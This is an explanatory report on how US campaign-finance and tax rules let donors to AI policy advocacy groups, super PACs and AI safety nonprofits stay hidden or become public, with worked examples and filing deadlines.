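# Donor Disclosure and Hidden Funding in US AI Policy Advocacy

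## Who pays to influence US AI policy, and when is a donor hidden?

Technology companies, their investors and people worried about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) spend money to influence how the United States regulates it. They hire lobbyists, buy advertisements about pending bills, and fund campaigns for and against candidates. Federal law requires some of the organisations that spend this money to publish their donors' names and lets others keep them private. Because money can move from one kind of organisation to the other, a voter who looks up an advertisement's funders may find a person, a company, or only the name of another group.

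Much of the spending concerns whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. Several states, including California, have passed AI laws, while efforts in Congress had stalled as of June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). One camp wants Congress to set a single national standard that would override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The other wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts them first. Both put money into the 2026 midterm elections. By September 2026, AI developers and a handful of executives and investors had given more than $180 million to politically active groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The nonprofit, which argues for tighter campaign-finance law, includes donors from both camps in that figure.

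### The legal forms

US tax law names nonprofit organisations after the paragraph of the Internal Revenue Code that exempts them from tax. A 501(c)(3) is a charity or a foundation, and donors can deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income. In exchange, it must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying (trying to influence legislation) can't be a substantial part of its work. According to Chung's (2025) report for Congress, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a charity that chooses to have its lobbying measured in dollars can spend at most $1 million a year on it free of tax, whatever the size of its budget. But nonpartisan research, and discussion of broad social problems that mentions no specific bill, may not count as lobbying, so a 501(c)(3) can still do a good deal to shape how officials think about AI.

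The IRS, the federal tax authority, lets a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, make lobbying its main activity. The organisation may also support or oppose candidates, as long as that is not its main activity. It generally does not have to tell the public who its donors are.

A super PAC (political action committee) exists to spend money on elections. Super PACs appeared in 2010, after two court rulings, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, lifted limits on election spending that candidates do not control. A super PAC can take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend without limit, but it cannot give money to a candidate or a party. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the disclosure rules. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* states that these reports do not necessarily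 reveal the person or company that originally provided the money.

Super PACs buy independent expenditures, which are messages that expressly call for the election or defeat of a particular candidate ("vote against Smith") and that the buyer did not coordinate with a campaign. Individuals, companies and other groups may also make independent expenditures, as the FEC's *Making independent expenditures* explains. An issue ad does not tell people how to vote. It might promote a policy, or warn that Smith's AI bill would eliminate jobs and give the phone number of Smith's office.

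Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. The term does not imply that the spending is illegal. Campaign Legal Center applies it to groups that spend on elections. Reporters use it more loosely, for almost any politically active 501(c)(4), including one that buys only issue ads. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in Transformer, which covers the politics of AI, says that a nonprofit that runs polls or holds educational events arguably has no vital need to name its funders, but that secrecy becomes a problem when the nonprofit passes money to super PACs.

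One political operation often runs several of these organizations because no single legal form does everything it wants. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on a race. A 501(c)(4) is better suited to influencing legislatures between elections, but it cannot make elections its main activity. So the same few people set up both and divide the work between them. The AI industry's largest network described this division openly in its launch announcement, preserved in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Its super PACs would make independent expenditures, and its 501(c)(4)s would develop policy, score legislators and run rapid-response campaigns. The network gave "maximum flexibility" as its reason. A 501(c)(4) gives donors privacy whether or not anyone founded it for that purpose, so the structure alone is poor evidence that the founders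 wanted to hide donors.

### The two networks and the other players

The Leading the Future network went public on 25 August 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reported its launch. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, lead the network. Its declared aim is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI. Moffatt and Vlasto say they want a national framework that creates jobs and protects users, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of political spending, says the network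 works to head off stricter regulation, chiefly by pushing for federal rules that would override stronger state ones. The lead super PAC, also called Leading the Future, passes money to one super PAC for Democratic races and another for Republican ones. An affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI, buys issue ads. In August 2026 that nonprofit announced a further super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who share its favourable view of data centres, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

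The Public First network launched later in 2025 in direct response to Leading the Future, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation*. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart. The network has a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, at its centre and three super PACs around it. Its stated aim is to promote AI safeguards and public oversight. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude and is the nonprofit's best-known donor, gave a fuller list of aims when it announced its first gift: transparency rules for the developers of the most powerful models, no preemption without stronger federal safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, critics suggest that Anthropic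 is pushing policies that would benefit its own business. Anthropic denies this and argues that effective rules would bring companies like itself more scrutiny.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Super PAC working across both parties | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Super PAC for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
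| Super PAC for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Later addition | Building the Future (super PAC, August 2026) | |

The practice of using one fund to finance both a Democratic and a Republican super PAC came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose network, Fairshake, spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Separate committees let the same donors back friendly candidates in both parties. The day after Leading the Future launched, Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, noted that it had the same mix of super PACs and 501(c)(4)s as Fairshake and shared a strategist with it, Vlasto, who had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. In early December 2026, Citation Needed put the Leading the Future network's independent expenditures at $37.6 million, of which half supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed Democrats. The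 Public First network's total was $23.3 million on 22 October 2026, two thirds of it in support of Democrats.

Splitting the money by party does not always satisfy donors. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and large Democratic donor, broke with Fairshake in 2024 after it bought $12 million of advertising for the Republican challenging Senator Sherrod Brown. Moore reports that a year later he was helping to fund Leading the Future alongside some of the same people.

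Meta also funds its own super PACs, including the American Technology Excellence Project for state races, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, all listed in Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) led by longtime Trump adviser Taylor Budowich, announced plans to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda. A number of AI safety nonprofits, many of them dependent on philanthropic grants, work through research, fellowships and policy advice. In late 2023, Carson also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit advocacy group that published *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*.

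### Hidden donors, hidden payees, hidden sponsors

People who complain about secrecy in political money may mean different things. The most common complaint is about hidden donors, whose identities the public cannot learn. A gift to a 501(c)(4) is private by default, though the donor can announce it, as Anthropic did.

Payees, as distinct from donors, are hidden when the public cannot learn who was paid to carry out a campaign, such as the firm that made the advertisements or bought the airtime. A super PAC must report both its donors and the recipients of its spending. In a May complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged that Think Big and American Mission had routed virtually all their payments through shell companies, which would hide the real recipients. The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with the law. The allegation does not depend on whether they disclosed their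 donors.

A sponsor is hidden when the audience cannot tell who is behind a message. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory, allegedly to organize a nationwide campaign to turn the public against its rival TikTok, as Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* recounts. Such a campaign need not mention a candidate. If it doesn't, the FEC's rules on election spending may not apply, and readers have only the name on the message to tell them who is behind it.

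In this invented example, a donor stays hidden even though everyone files truthfully. A Ms Hale gives $2 million in March to the Sensible Technology Alliance, a 501(c)(4), without saying how the Alliance should use it. In April the Alliance gives $1.5 million to a super PAC, the Lakeside Voters Fund, which buys television advertisements urging people to vote against a congressman. The Fund reports its donors to the FEC, as the law requires, and the public entry reads "Sensible Technology Alliance, $1.5 million". The entry does not name Hale, and the Alliance generally has no duty to publish her name anywhere else. If Hale had given the money directly to the Fund, the entry would have named her.

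Real entries look much the same. Citation Needed's list of donors to the Public First super PACs includes "Public First Action Inc.", which gave $1 million on 24 February 2026. The super PACs' reports don't show whose money that was.

In the Leading the Future network, money has also flowed in the opposite direction, from a super PAC that names its donors to the nonprofit Build American AI. Outsiders can see what the super PAC gave the nonprofit, but not what anyone else gave it. Build American AI now has its own super PAC, Building the Future. On 1 December 2026, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* put Building the Future's spending at $2.51 million, all of it in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. The tracker listed no money raised, because its figures for receipts ran only to 30 September.

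## What must each kind of organisation disclose, and when?

Organisations that spend money on politics report to two federal agencies on different timetables. Nonprofits file one return a year with the IRS, and the public often can't read it until long after the next election. Super PACs file with the FEC monthly or quarterly and must report large advertising purchases within a day or two. A nonprofit has to report to the FEC only for certain activities, such as buying an ad that urges people to vote against a congressman.

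### Charities and foundations

Both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organisations report their income, spending and officers' pay on Form 990. The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the financial year ends, and any organisation that asks for a six-month extension gets one. A group whose financial year is the calendar year has until 17 May 2027 to report on 2026 (the 15th is a Saturday), or until 15 November 2027 with the extension. Both kinds of organisation must give a copy of the return to anyone who requests it.

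Charities report their donors on Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity to list the name, address and total gifts of anyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. A charity with broad public support can list only those whose gifts also exceed 2% of everything it raised. If it raised $700,000, the threshold is $14,000, so it can leave out a donor who gave $11,000. If it raised $50 million, it can leave out a donor who gave $900,000.

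The public copy of a charity's Schedule B omits contributors' names. The tax code lets the IRS publish these names only for private foundations and "section 527" political organisations, which include parties and super PACs. The IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020) explains that the names are confidential for all other organisations, and that a charity may remove them before handing over a copy. The size of each gift stays visible unless it would identify the donor.

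A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It files a different return, Form 990-PF, and must make its contributors' identities public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. The form also lists every grant, with the recipient and the amount. Congress has regulated foundations more strictly than other charities since 1969, largely because a foundation does not depend on many donors who might monitor it.

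Public charities must also list their grants to other US organisations that received more than $5,000 from them. So a researcher can often find out which institutions funded an advocacy group by searching the returns of likely funders, even though the group's own return does not name them. The method fails when an individual gives directly to a public charity, because individuals do not publish their tax returns.

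Some donors object even to confidential reporting. In November 2026, a privacy group told a federal court in Washington that the IRS's donor reporting rule violates the First Amendment, according to Law360's *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told*. In 2021, the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the same donor schedules in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*.

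The $1 million ceiling on lobbying applies only to charities with budgets of at least $17 million. Under the same dollar test, a charity may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. No more than a quarter of this allowance may go on "grassroots" lobbying, which asks the public to press legislators. Charities report the totals on Form 990. Private foundations face a tax on lobbying so heavy that it amounts to a ban, though they may give general support to charities that lobby.

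The ban on campaigning by 501(c)(3)s covers published statements for or against a candidate. Churches have come closest to loosening it. In July 2025 the IRS and a group of religious organisations proposed a settlement that would let a church speak to its congregation about politics during services. A federal judge in Texas ruled on 31 March 2026 that courts lack the authority to approve it, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Loses Bid to Approve Deal Allowing Church Political Speech* (2026). The Justice Department has since told an appeals court that it largely agrees with the churches, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). The proposed settlement covered only churches, so research institutes and AI policy charities still could not have endorsed candidates.

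### Social welfare organisations

Until 2018 a 501(c)(4) also had to give the IRS the names of everyone who contributed $5,000 or more, although the IRS kept them confidential. The agency dropped the requirement that year, but a federal court in Montana set the change aside in July 2019 because the agency had not first asked the public for comments. The Treasury then asked for comments, received 8,387, and dropped the requirement again in a final rule issued on 28 May 2020. A 501(c)(4) now enters "N/A" where a donor's name would go, but it must still keep the names and give them to the IRS if asked.

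The IRS gave two main reasons for the rule. It said that it uses donors' names mainly during an examination, when it can request them anyway, and that holding them risks leaks, which had already happened in some cases. Opponents replied that the names help the agency decide whom to examine and that a request would tip off an organisation with something to hide. The IRS answered that it opens every examination with a letter, so the organisation already knows. Opponents also warned that the rule would make it easier to influence elections anonymously.

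The IRS no longer routinely receives donors' names, and some commenters pointed out that state regulators had relied on getting them from the IRS. In its announcement, the IRS said the change would have no effect on transparency. This is correct for ordinary readers of tax returns, since the names were never public.

The public can still see the amounts. If a single donor gives a 501(c)(4) $1 million, the group's Schedule B should show "N/A" beside $1,000,000. A reader who suspects that a particular person gave $1 million can check whether the group reported a gift of that size, but cannot confirm who made it. As an exception, the IRS treats contributors' names as public if the organisation lists them on its application for tax exemption.

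It is unclear how much a 501(c)(4) may spend on elections. The statute requires it to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. Under a 1959 regulation, "exclusively" means "primarily", and campaigning for or against candidates does not count as social welfare. The IRS therefore concluded, most clearly in a 1981 ruling, that a 501(c)(4) may campaign as long as that is not its primary activity. No regulation defines "primarily". The customary limit of under half of spending comes from remarks and training materials. In 2015 the IRS commissioner, John Koskinen, said that an organisation was safe if it spent "less than 49 percent" of its money on politics.

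The IRS has since argued for a stricter reading in court. It had denied 501(c)(4) status to Freedom Path, a conservative nonprofit that applied in 2011, and it defended the denial by arguing that campaigning must not be "more than insubstantial". It put that limit at significantly less than 49% but did not name a figure. In *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the standards the agency had applied were unconstitutionally vague. The court also rejected both sides' proposed replacements and ordered them to submit new ones, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)*. At a hearing on 12 May 2026, the government opposed any bright-line test, according to Glover's *US Asks Court To Reject Bright-Line IRS Political Activity Test* (2026). Tuck, Dickerson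 and Reid's *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules* (2025) reports that another court has applied a standard under which a 501(c)(4) can lose its exemption over a single significant activity outside its exempt purpose. The IRS cannot easily settle the matter itself, because since the 2016 budget Congress has barred it from issuing new rules on the question.

The vague standards matter especially for issue ads. An ad that says "vote against Smith" clearly counts as campaigning. For other ads, the IRS weighs a list of factors. An ad looks more like campaigning if it names a candidate, runs during the campaign, targets voters in that race, describes the candidate's position on an issue that divides the candidates, and is not part of a longer series of similar ads. It looks less like campaigning if it names a specific bill and runs just before a vote on it. Suppose a 501(c)(4)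 runs an ad three weeks before the election telling voters in Smith's district that Smith sold them out on AI and data centres. The IRS might count the ad's cost towards the group's limit on campaigning, even though the ad never mentions voting.

An organisation that breaks the limit can lose its 501(c)(4) status and become a section 527 organisation, which has to name its donors. Campaign-finance law also requires a group whose major purpose is to influence federal elections to register with the FEC as a political committee and disclose its donors. So a 501(c)(4) that wants to keep its donors private has two reasons to hold its election spending below half.

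Gifts to 501(c)(4)s and super PACs are not tax-deductible and incur no federal gift tax, so a donor giving cash has little tax reason to prefer one over the other. A donor who gives a super PAC shares that have risen in value owes capital gains tax as if they had sold them, but owes none if they give the same shares to a 501(c)(4). The 501(c)(4) itself may owe tax on its campaign spending, but the taxable amount cannot exceed its net investment income, as Midpage's *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* explains. Freedom Path had no investment income, so it owed none of this tax.

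### Super PACs

A super PAC must name everyone who has given it more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date and amount of each gift and, for individuals, their address, occupation and employer. In an election year it can file monthly or quarterly. Monthly reports are due on the 20th of the following month. The FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* sets quarterly deadlines of 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. In a year without a regular federal election, a quarterly filer normally reports only twice. Leading the Future went public in August 2025, and its donors' names appeared in its year-end report, filed at the end of January 2026. According to NOTUS (2026), that report listed $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman, his wife, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

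Other reports are tied to elections. Quarterly filers that spend money on a primary must report 12 days before it if they have not already reported the activity. Monthly filers do not file before primaries. A monthly filer that received a donation on 1 June 2026 did not have to name the donor until 20 July, four weeks after New York's primary. Every active super PAC files a report before the general election. In 2026 this report covered the period up to 14 October and was due on 22 October. The next one was due on 3 December, according to the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports*. Voters therefore could not learn from these reports who gave to a super PAC between 15 October and election day, 3 November, until a month after the election.

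Super PACs must disclose their spending much sooner. Once a super PAC's independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, it must report them within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. For the 2026 general election, this period ran from 15 October to 1 November, according to ISPolitical's *When Are the FEC Filing Deadlines?*. These reports show the candidate, the amount and the firm that received the payment, but not the donors who supplied the money.

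### When a nonprofit buys its own ads

A 501(c)(4) that makes more than $250 of independent expenditures in a year must report them to the FEC. An ad counts if it expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat, most clearly with phrases such as "vote for", "elect", "defeat" or "reject". The FEC also counts an ad without such phrases if, close to an election, reasonable people could read it only as a call to elect or defeat someone. NOTUS says that nonprofits that avoid the phrases owe only an annual return to the IRS, which is true of most of their ads but not of broadcast ads near an election.

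Campaign-finance law calls these exceptions electioneering communications. They are ads on broadcast, cable or satellite television or radio that name a federal candidate, reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state, and run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. In 2026 the general-election window opened on 4 September. A group that spends more than $10,000 on such ads in a year must report them within 24 hours. It must also name people who gave $1,000 or more, but under FEC rules this applies only to people who gave to fund electioneering communications, not to people who supported the group's work in general. The rules do not cover leaflets, text messages or online video, so a group can run a YouTube ad praising or attacking a candidate the day before the election without reporting it to the FEC, provided the ad avoids express advocacy.

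The rules on which donors a nonprofit must name for express advocacy have been in dispute for over a decade. In 2012 Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, filed a complaint against Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) that went on to make more than $100 million of independent expenditures without naming any contributors. The complaint concerned a Tampa fundraiser attended by Karl Rove, an adviser to Crossroads. Rove told the guests that a donor would give $3 million to help elect Josh Mandel, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio, and wanted others to match it, and they gave $1.3 million.

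At the time, the FEC's 1980 rule required a group to name only those who had given money for the particular ad it was reporting. The FEC's lawyers found no sign that the Mandel donor had a particular ad in mind, so they concluded that Crossroads did not have to name the donor. The commissioners split 3–3 and closed the case. CREW sued and won, and the appeals court upheld the ruling. Srinivasan (2020), in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission*, wrote for the court that the rule contradicted the statute in two ways. A nonprofit that buys independent expenditures must name everyone who gave it more than $200 in the year to influence federal elections, whether or not they had any ad in mind. It must also indicate which of them gave to support independent expenditures.

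The ruling did not settle what it means to give money to influence an election. When discussing whether Crossroads could appeal, the court said the group would have to disclose "nearly all contributions" it received in any period when it bought such ads. But Srinivasan expressly declined to define the precise scope of the duty. In 2022 the FEC's commissioners could not agree on new wording, so they deleted the old language and added a reference to the court's decision.

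*FEC Emergency Rule Affirms Greater Donor Disclosure Requirements for Nonprofits* (2022), a newsletter by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the commissioners then split over what the decision required. The three Republicans thought a group must name a donor only if the donor earmarked the gift for express advocacy or gave in response to a request for money to pay for it. Two Democrats held in an enforcement case that a group had to disclose nearly all donations from the period. A nonprofit that follows the Republicans' view can pay for a "vote against Smith" ad out of unrestricted gifts without naming any donors. The law firm expected many nonprofits to avoid the risk by buying other kinds of ads.

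A nonprofit that names its contributors may not do so until after the election. After the first ruling against it, the FEC advised that nonprofits no longer had to name contributors in their 24-hour and 48-hour reports, according to LexBlog's *FEC Issues New Guidance on Donor Disclosure for Entities Making Independent Expenditures* (2018). Nonprofits name them in quarterly reports instead, and the report covering ads bought in the last weeks before the 2026 election is due on 31 January 2027.

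These rules on contributors apply to a nonprofit that buys the ads itself. A nonprofit that gives money to a super PAC instead does not have to file its own report. Srinivasan called such organisations a kind of "pass-through, non-disclosure vehicle".

### Straw donors and federal contractors

Federal law bans contributions in another person's name. Someone who gives a friend money to donate to a super PAC breaks the law, as does the friend who knowingly goes along with it. The ban also covers giving through nonprofits. If a donor gives to a 501(c)(4) on the understanding that it will pass the money to a super PAC, the donor is the true contributor, and the super PAC must report the donor's name. If the donor gives without conditions and the nonprofit decides for itself to support the super PAC, the nonprofit is the contributor. A super PAC report that names only the nonprofit looks the same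 in both cases. The ban is hard to enforce because only the donor and the nonprofit know what they said to each other.

A complaint to the FEC by two Georgia voters shows how outsiders have to argue such a case. *Amended Complaint* (Shklovsky and Lewicki, 2023) alleges that an unknown donor used a chain of nonprofits to influence Georgia's 2020 Senate elections. According to the complaint, the American Coalition for Conservative Policies, a new 501(c)(4), received $5 million from a single source and passed nearly all of it to two other nonprofits. One of them gave $1.475 million to a super PAC, just under half of what it had received, and then sent $1.5 million to the other, which gave $1.32 million to three super PACs. The complaint treats the amounts as a sign of planning, because super PAC contributions made up less than half of each nonprofit's spending, so none had to register as a political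 committee. As further evidence, it says the nonprofits shared staff and did almost nothing after 2020.

These are allegations, and the pattern does not prove that the donor gave instructions. Shklovsky and Lewicki acknowledge this by offering alternative theories, including one in which the first nonprofit, rather than the donor, directed the money. They had to work largely from tax returns. The Coalition's 2020 return is dated 15 November 2021, more than a year after the general election, and does not name the source of the $5 million.

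Companies with federal contracts also may not contribute to candidates, parties or political committees, including super PACs, from the start of negotiations until the work is complete. This applies to companies that sell AI services to federal agencies, and they can't get round the ban by giving through a nonprofit. But their executives may give their own money, and the companies may fund a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying and policy advertising. If a company bars the nonprofit from spending its gift on federal elections, that restriction can serve a legal purpose, besides any effect on the company's reputation.

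### Lobbying and state ballot measures

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists to file reports within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The reports name the client, the lobbyists, the bills and issues they worked on and the chambers or agencies they contacted, and give a rounded total for the cost. They can show that an AI company lobbied the Senate on preemption in the spring, but not which senators it met or what it asked for. Advertising that urges the public to call Congress generally doesn't count as lobbying under the Act. A nonprofit that lobbies doesn't have to list its ordinary donors. It must name another organisation only if that organisation gave more than $5,000 towards its lobbying in a quarter and also took an active part in planning or supervising the work.

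Federal campaign-finance law covers elections to federal office, so state law governs committees that support or oppose a state ballot measure. Donors can generally give these committees unlimited amounts, and some states require more disclosure than the FEC does. In California, a ballot committee must report a contribution of $1,000 or more within 24 hours during the 90 days before the election, and its ads must list its largest donors of $50,000 or more. A nonprofit that spends more than $50,000 in a year on California campaigns must generally report its own donors, working back from the most recent gift, so it may have to name donors it could keep private in a federal race.

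### One million dollars in February 2026

Another example with Ms Hale, the invented donor, shows how these rules work in practice. She gives $1 million on 10 February 2026, and every organisation involved reports truthfully and on time.

Suppose she gives it to the Lakeside Voters Fund, the super PAC. If the Fund files monthly, the public learns her name, her employer and the amount by 20 March 2026. If it files quarterly, the deadline is 15 April, unless it must file a pre-primary report sooner. Texas held its primary on 3 March. A quarterly filer that spent money there had to report by 19 February everything it had received through 11 February, so Hale's name would have become public nine days after she gave. If she had waited until 12 February, it could have stayed private until April.

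Now suppose she gives the money to the Sensible Technology Alliance, the 501(c)(4), which spends it on online issue ads about an AI bill. The Alliance files no report with the FEC. Its Form 990 for 2026 is due on 17 May 2027, or on 15 November 2027 with an extension, a year after the midterms. The form shows the Alliance's total income and spending, but its Schedule B lists a $1 million gift from "N/A", so the public never learns Hale's name from a filing. If the Alliance had bought television ads that named a candidate in the weeks before an election, it would have had to report them within 24 hours, but would have named Hale only if she had given for that purpose.

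In the remaining case, Hale gives the Alliance $1 million without conditions, and the Alliance gives $1 million to the Lakeside Voters Fund on 25 February. The Fund publicly reports the Alliance's contribution by 20 March or 15 April, depending on how often it files. In 2027, the Alliance's Form 990 confirms the transfer and again shows $1 million from "N/A". The two entries suggest a connection, but money is interchangeable, and the Alliance may have had other large donors. To stay within the customary limit, the Alliance also has to spend more than $1 million that year on work other than campaigning. If Hale had told the Alliance to pass the money on, the law would have required the Fund to name her in its spring report.

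The table sets out the main federal rules, with California as an example of state law. The deadlines for annual returns are for organisations whose financial year is the calendar year.

| Organisation or activity | Who is named | To whom | How soon | Above what sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Donors | IRS only; the public sees amounts | May to November of the following year | $5,000, or 2% of contributions for many charities if that is more |
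| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Donors and grant recipients | IRS and public | May to November of the following year | $5,000 for donors; every grant |
| 501(c)(4), annual return | No donors; amounts only | IRS and public | May to November of the following year | $5,000 |
| 501(c)(4) making independent expenditures | People who gave to influence federal elections (commissioners dispute who counts) | FEC and public | Quarterly | $200, once spending passes $250 a year |
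| 501(c)(4) buying electioneering communications | People who gave to fund them | FEC and public | 24 hours | $1,000, once spending passes $10,000 a year |
| Super PAC, donors | All donors, including nonprofits | FEC and public | Monthly or quarterly in election years, plus reports around elections | $200 a year |
| Super PAC, independent expenditures | Candidate and payee | FEC and public | 48 hours; 24 hours in the last 20 days | $10,000; $1,000 in the last 20 days |
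| Federal lobbying | Client, lobbyists, and organisations that help to fund and direct the work | Congress and public | 20 days after each quarter | $5,000 a quarter for those organisations |
| Ballot committee in California | Donors | State and public | 24 hours in the last 90 days | $1,000 |

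## How visible is the philanthropic money behind AI safety groups?

A small number of very wealthy people supply most of the money behind AI safety groups. Charities and 501(c)(4)s do not have to name their donors publicly, but some of these donors publish their grants, so a reader can often learn more from the funder than from the group. Much less is on record when money passes through an intermediary or when an individual gives without announcing it.

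### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in late 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Most of the $7 billion it had given away by September 2026 came from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That total includes other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted $400 million in published AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, came next with $60 million. Coefficient accounted for roughly 70% of the overview's total, though many of the figures are best guesses and some money may be counted twice.

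Tuna and Moskovitz hold and give their money through several legal entities. Their private foundation, Good Ventures, had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, and must list every grant on its Form 990-PF. They also sit on the board of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that received $79.3 million in contributions in 2024 and spent $58.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Most of the Action Fund's money comes from the couple, according to InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Advisors*, a profile on a conservative research site. The fund's lobbying is harder to follow. It filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each disclosing $110,000 in spending with the firm Kyle House Group, according to Legis1. Neither specified an area of interest, Legis1 shows, so it is unclear from the reports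 whether the lobbying concerned AI.

Coefficient Giving lists the "vast majority" of its grants on its website, usually within a few months, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. In rare cases it leaves a grant off the list because publication could endanger the recipient, invade its privacy or make its work much less effective. An earlier policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, gave a more openly political reason, that some grantees work on contentious issues and publication "could help their opponents prepare to counter them". The funder stopped naming most individual recipients in 2023 and stopped writing a summary page for most grants in mid-2025.

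Outsiders do not know how much AI funding Coefficient leaves off its website. It reportedly gave away about $1 billion in 2025, but that figure covers every cause, so subtracting the $400 million of published AI grants does not show how much AI funding is unpublished. Good Ventures' tax return offers a partial check because it includes any of the foundation's grants that the website omits, but it comes out much later and does not cover grants that the couple make by other routes.

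### Horizon and the Center for AI Safety

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology experts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to it from 2022 to 2024, as recorded in tax returns, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, two charities that manage donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds recommend which charities should receive the money, but the managing charity makes the grant in its own name, and its tax return does not identify the donor. The original source of nearly half the recorded money is therefore unclear. It could be Moskovitz and Tuna, who fund Good Ventures, or people with no connection to them.

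The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a research and education charity in San Francisco that organised a 2023 letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13 million in recorded grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024, including $9.2 million from Good Ventures and $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit. These totals exclude individuals' direct gifts.

CAIS has a 501(c)(4) counterpart for lobbying, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A private foundation such as Good Ventures can readily fund the charity's research but not lobbying, so an action fund has to rely more on individuals and other 501(c)(4)s. Money for lobbying is therefore usually harder to trace than money for research.

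Contributions to the Action Fund rose from $718,870 in 2023 to $3.5 million in 2024, according to tax data published by Siviq. In 2024 it paid outside lobbyists $501,237 and co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The electronic copy of its return shows "RESTRICTED" in place of each donor's name and gift amount. The amounts should appear on the copy that the Action Fund must provide on request, but someone searching online finds only the total.

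One donor has disclosed much of what the return omits. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, publishes his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists gifts from him of $1 million each to CAIS and its Action Fund in 2024. The fund's 2024 grant round recommended another $1.6 million for the Action Fund. If the Action Fund received the full $2.6 million in 2024, published grants would account for about three quarters of the contributions it received that year. However, the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warns that some recommended grants might not go ahead, and others may have arrived the following year.

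Dan Hendrycks leads both CAIS and the Action Fund, yet the Action Fund's return lists no related organisation. This may be correct, because the question on the form is about legal control, and two groups can share a name and a leader without one controlling the other. But a reader who relied on that answer would miss the connection.

The same grant lists include other advocacy groups. Open Philanthropy published a grant of $3 million over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation for general support. Tallinn's 2025 list includes $516,000 for Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws. Neither group was legally required to name these donors publicly. The lists do not show how much each group depends on these donors, so a reader has to wait for the group's Form 990 and compare the grant with its total income.

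### Where the published grants stop

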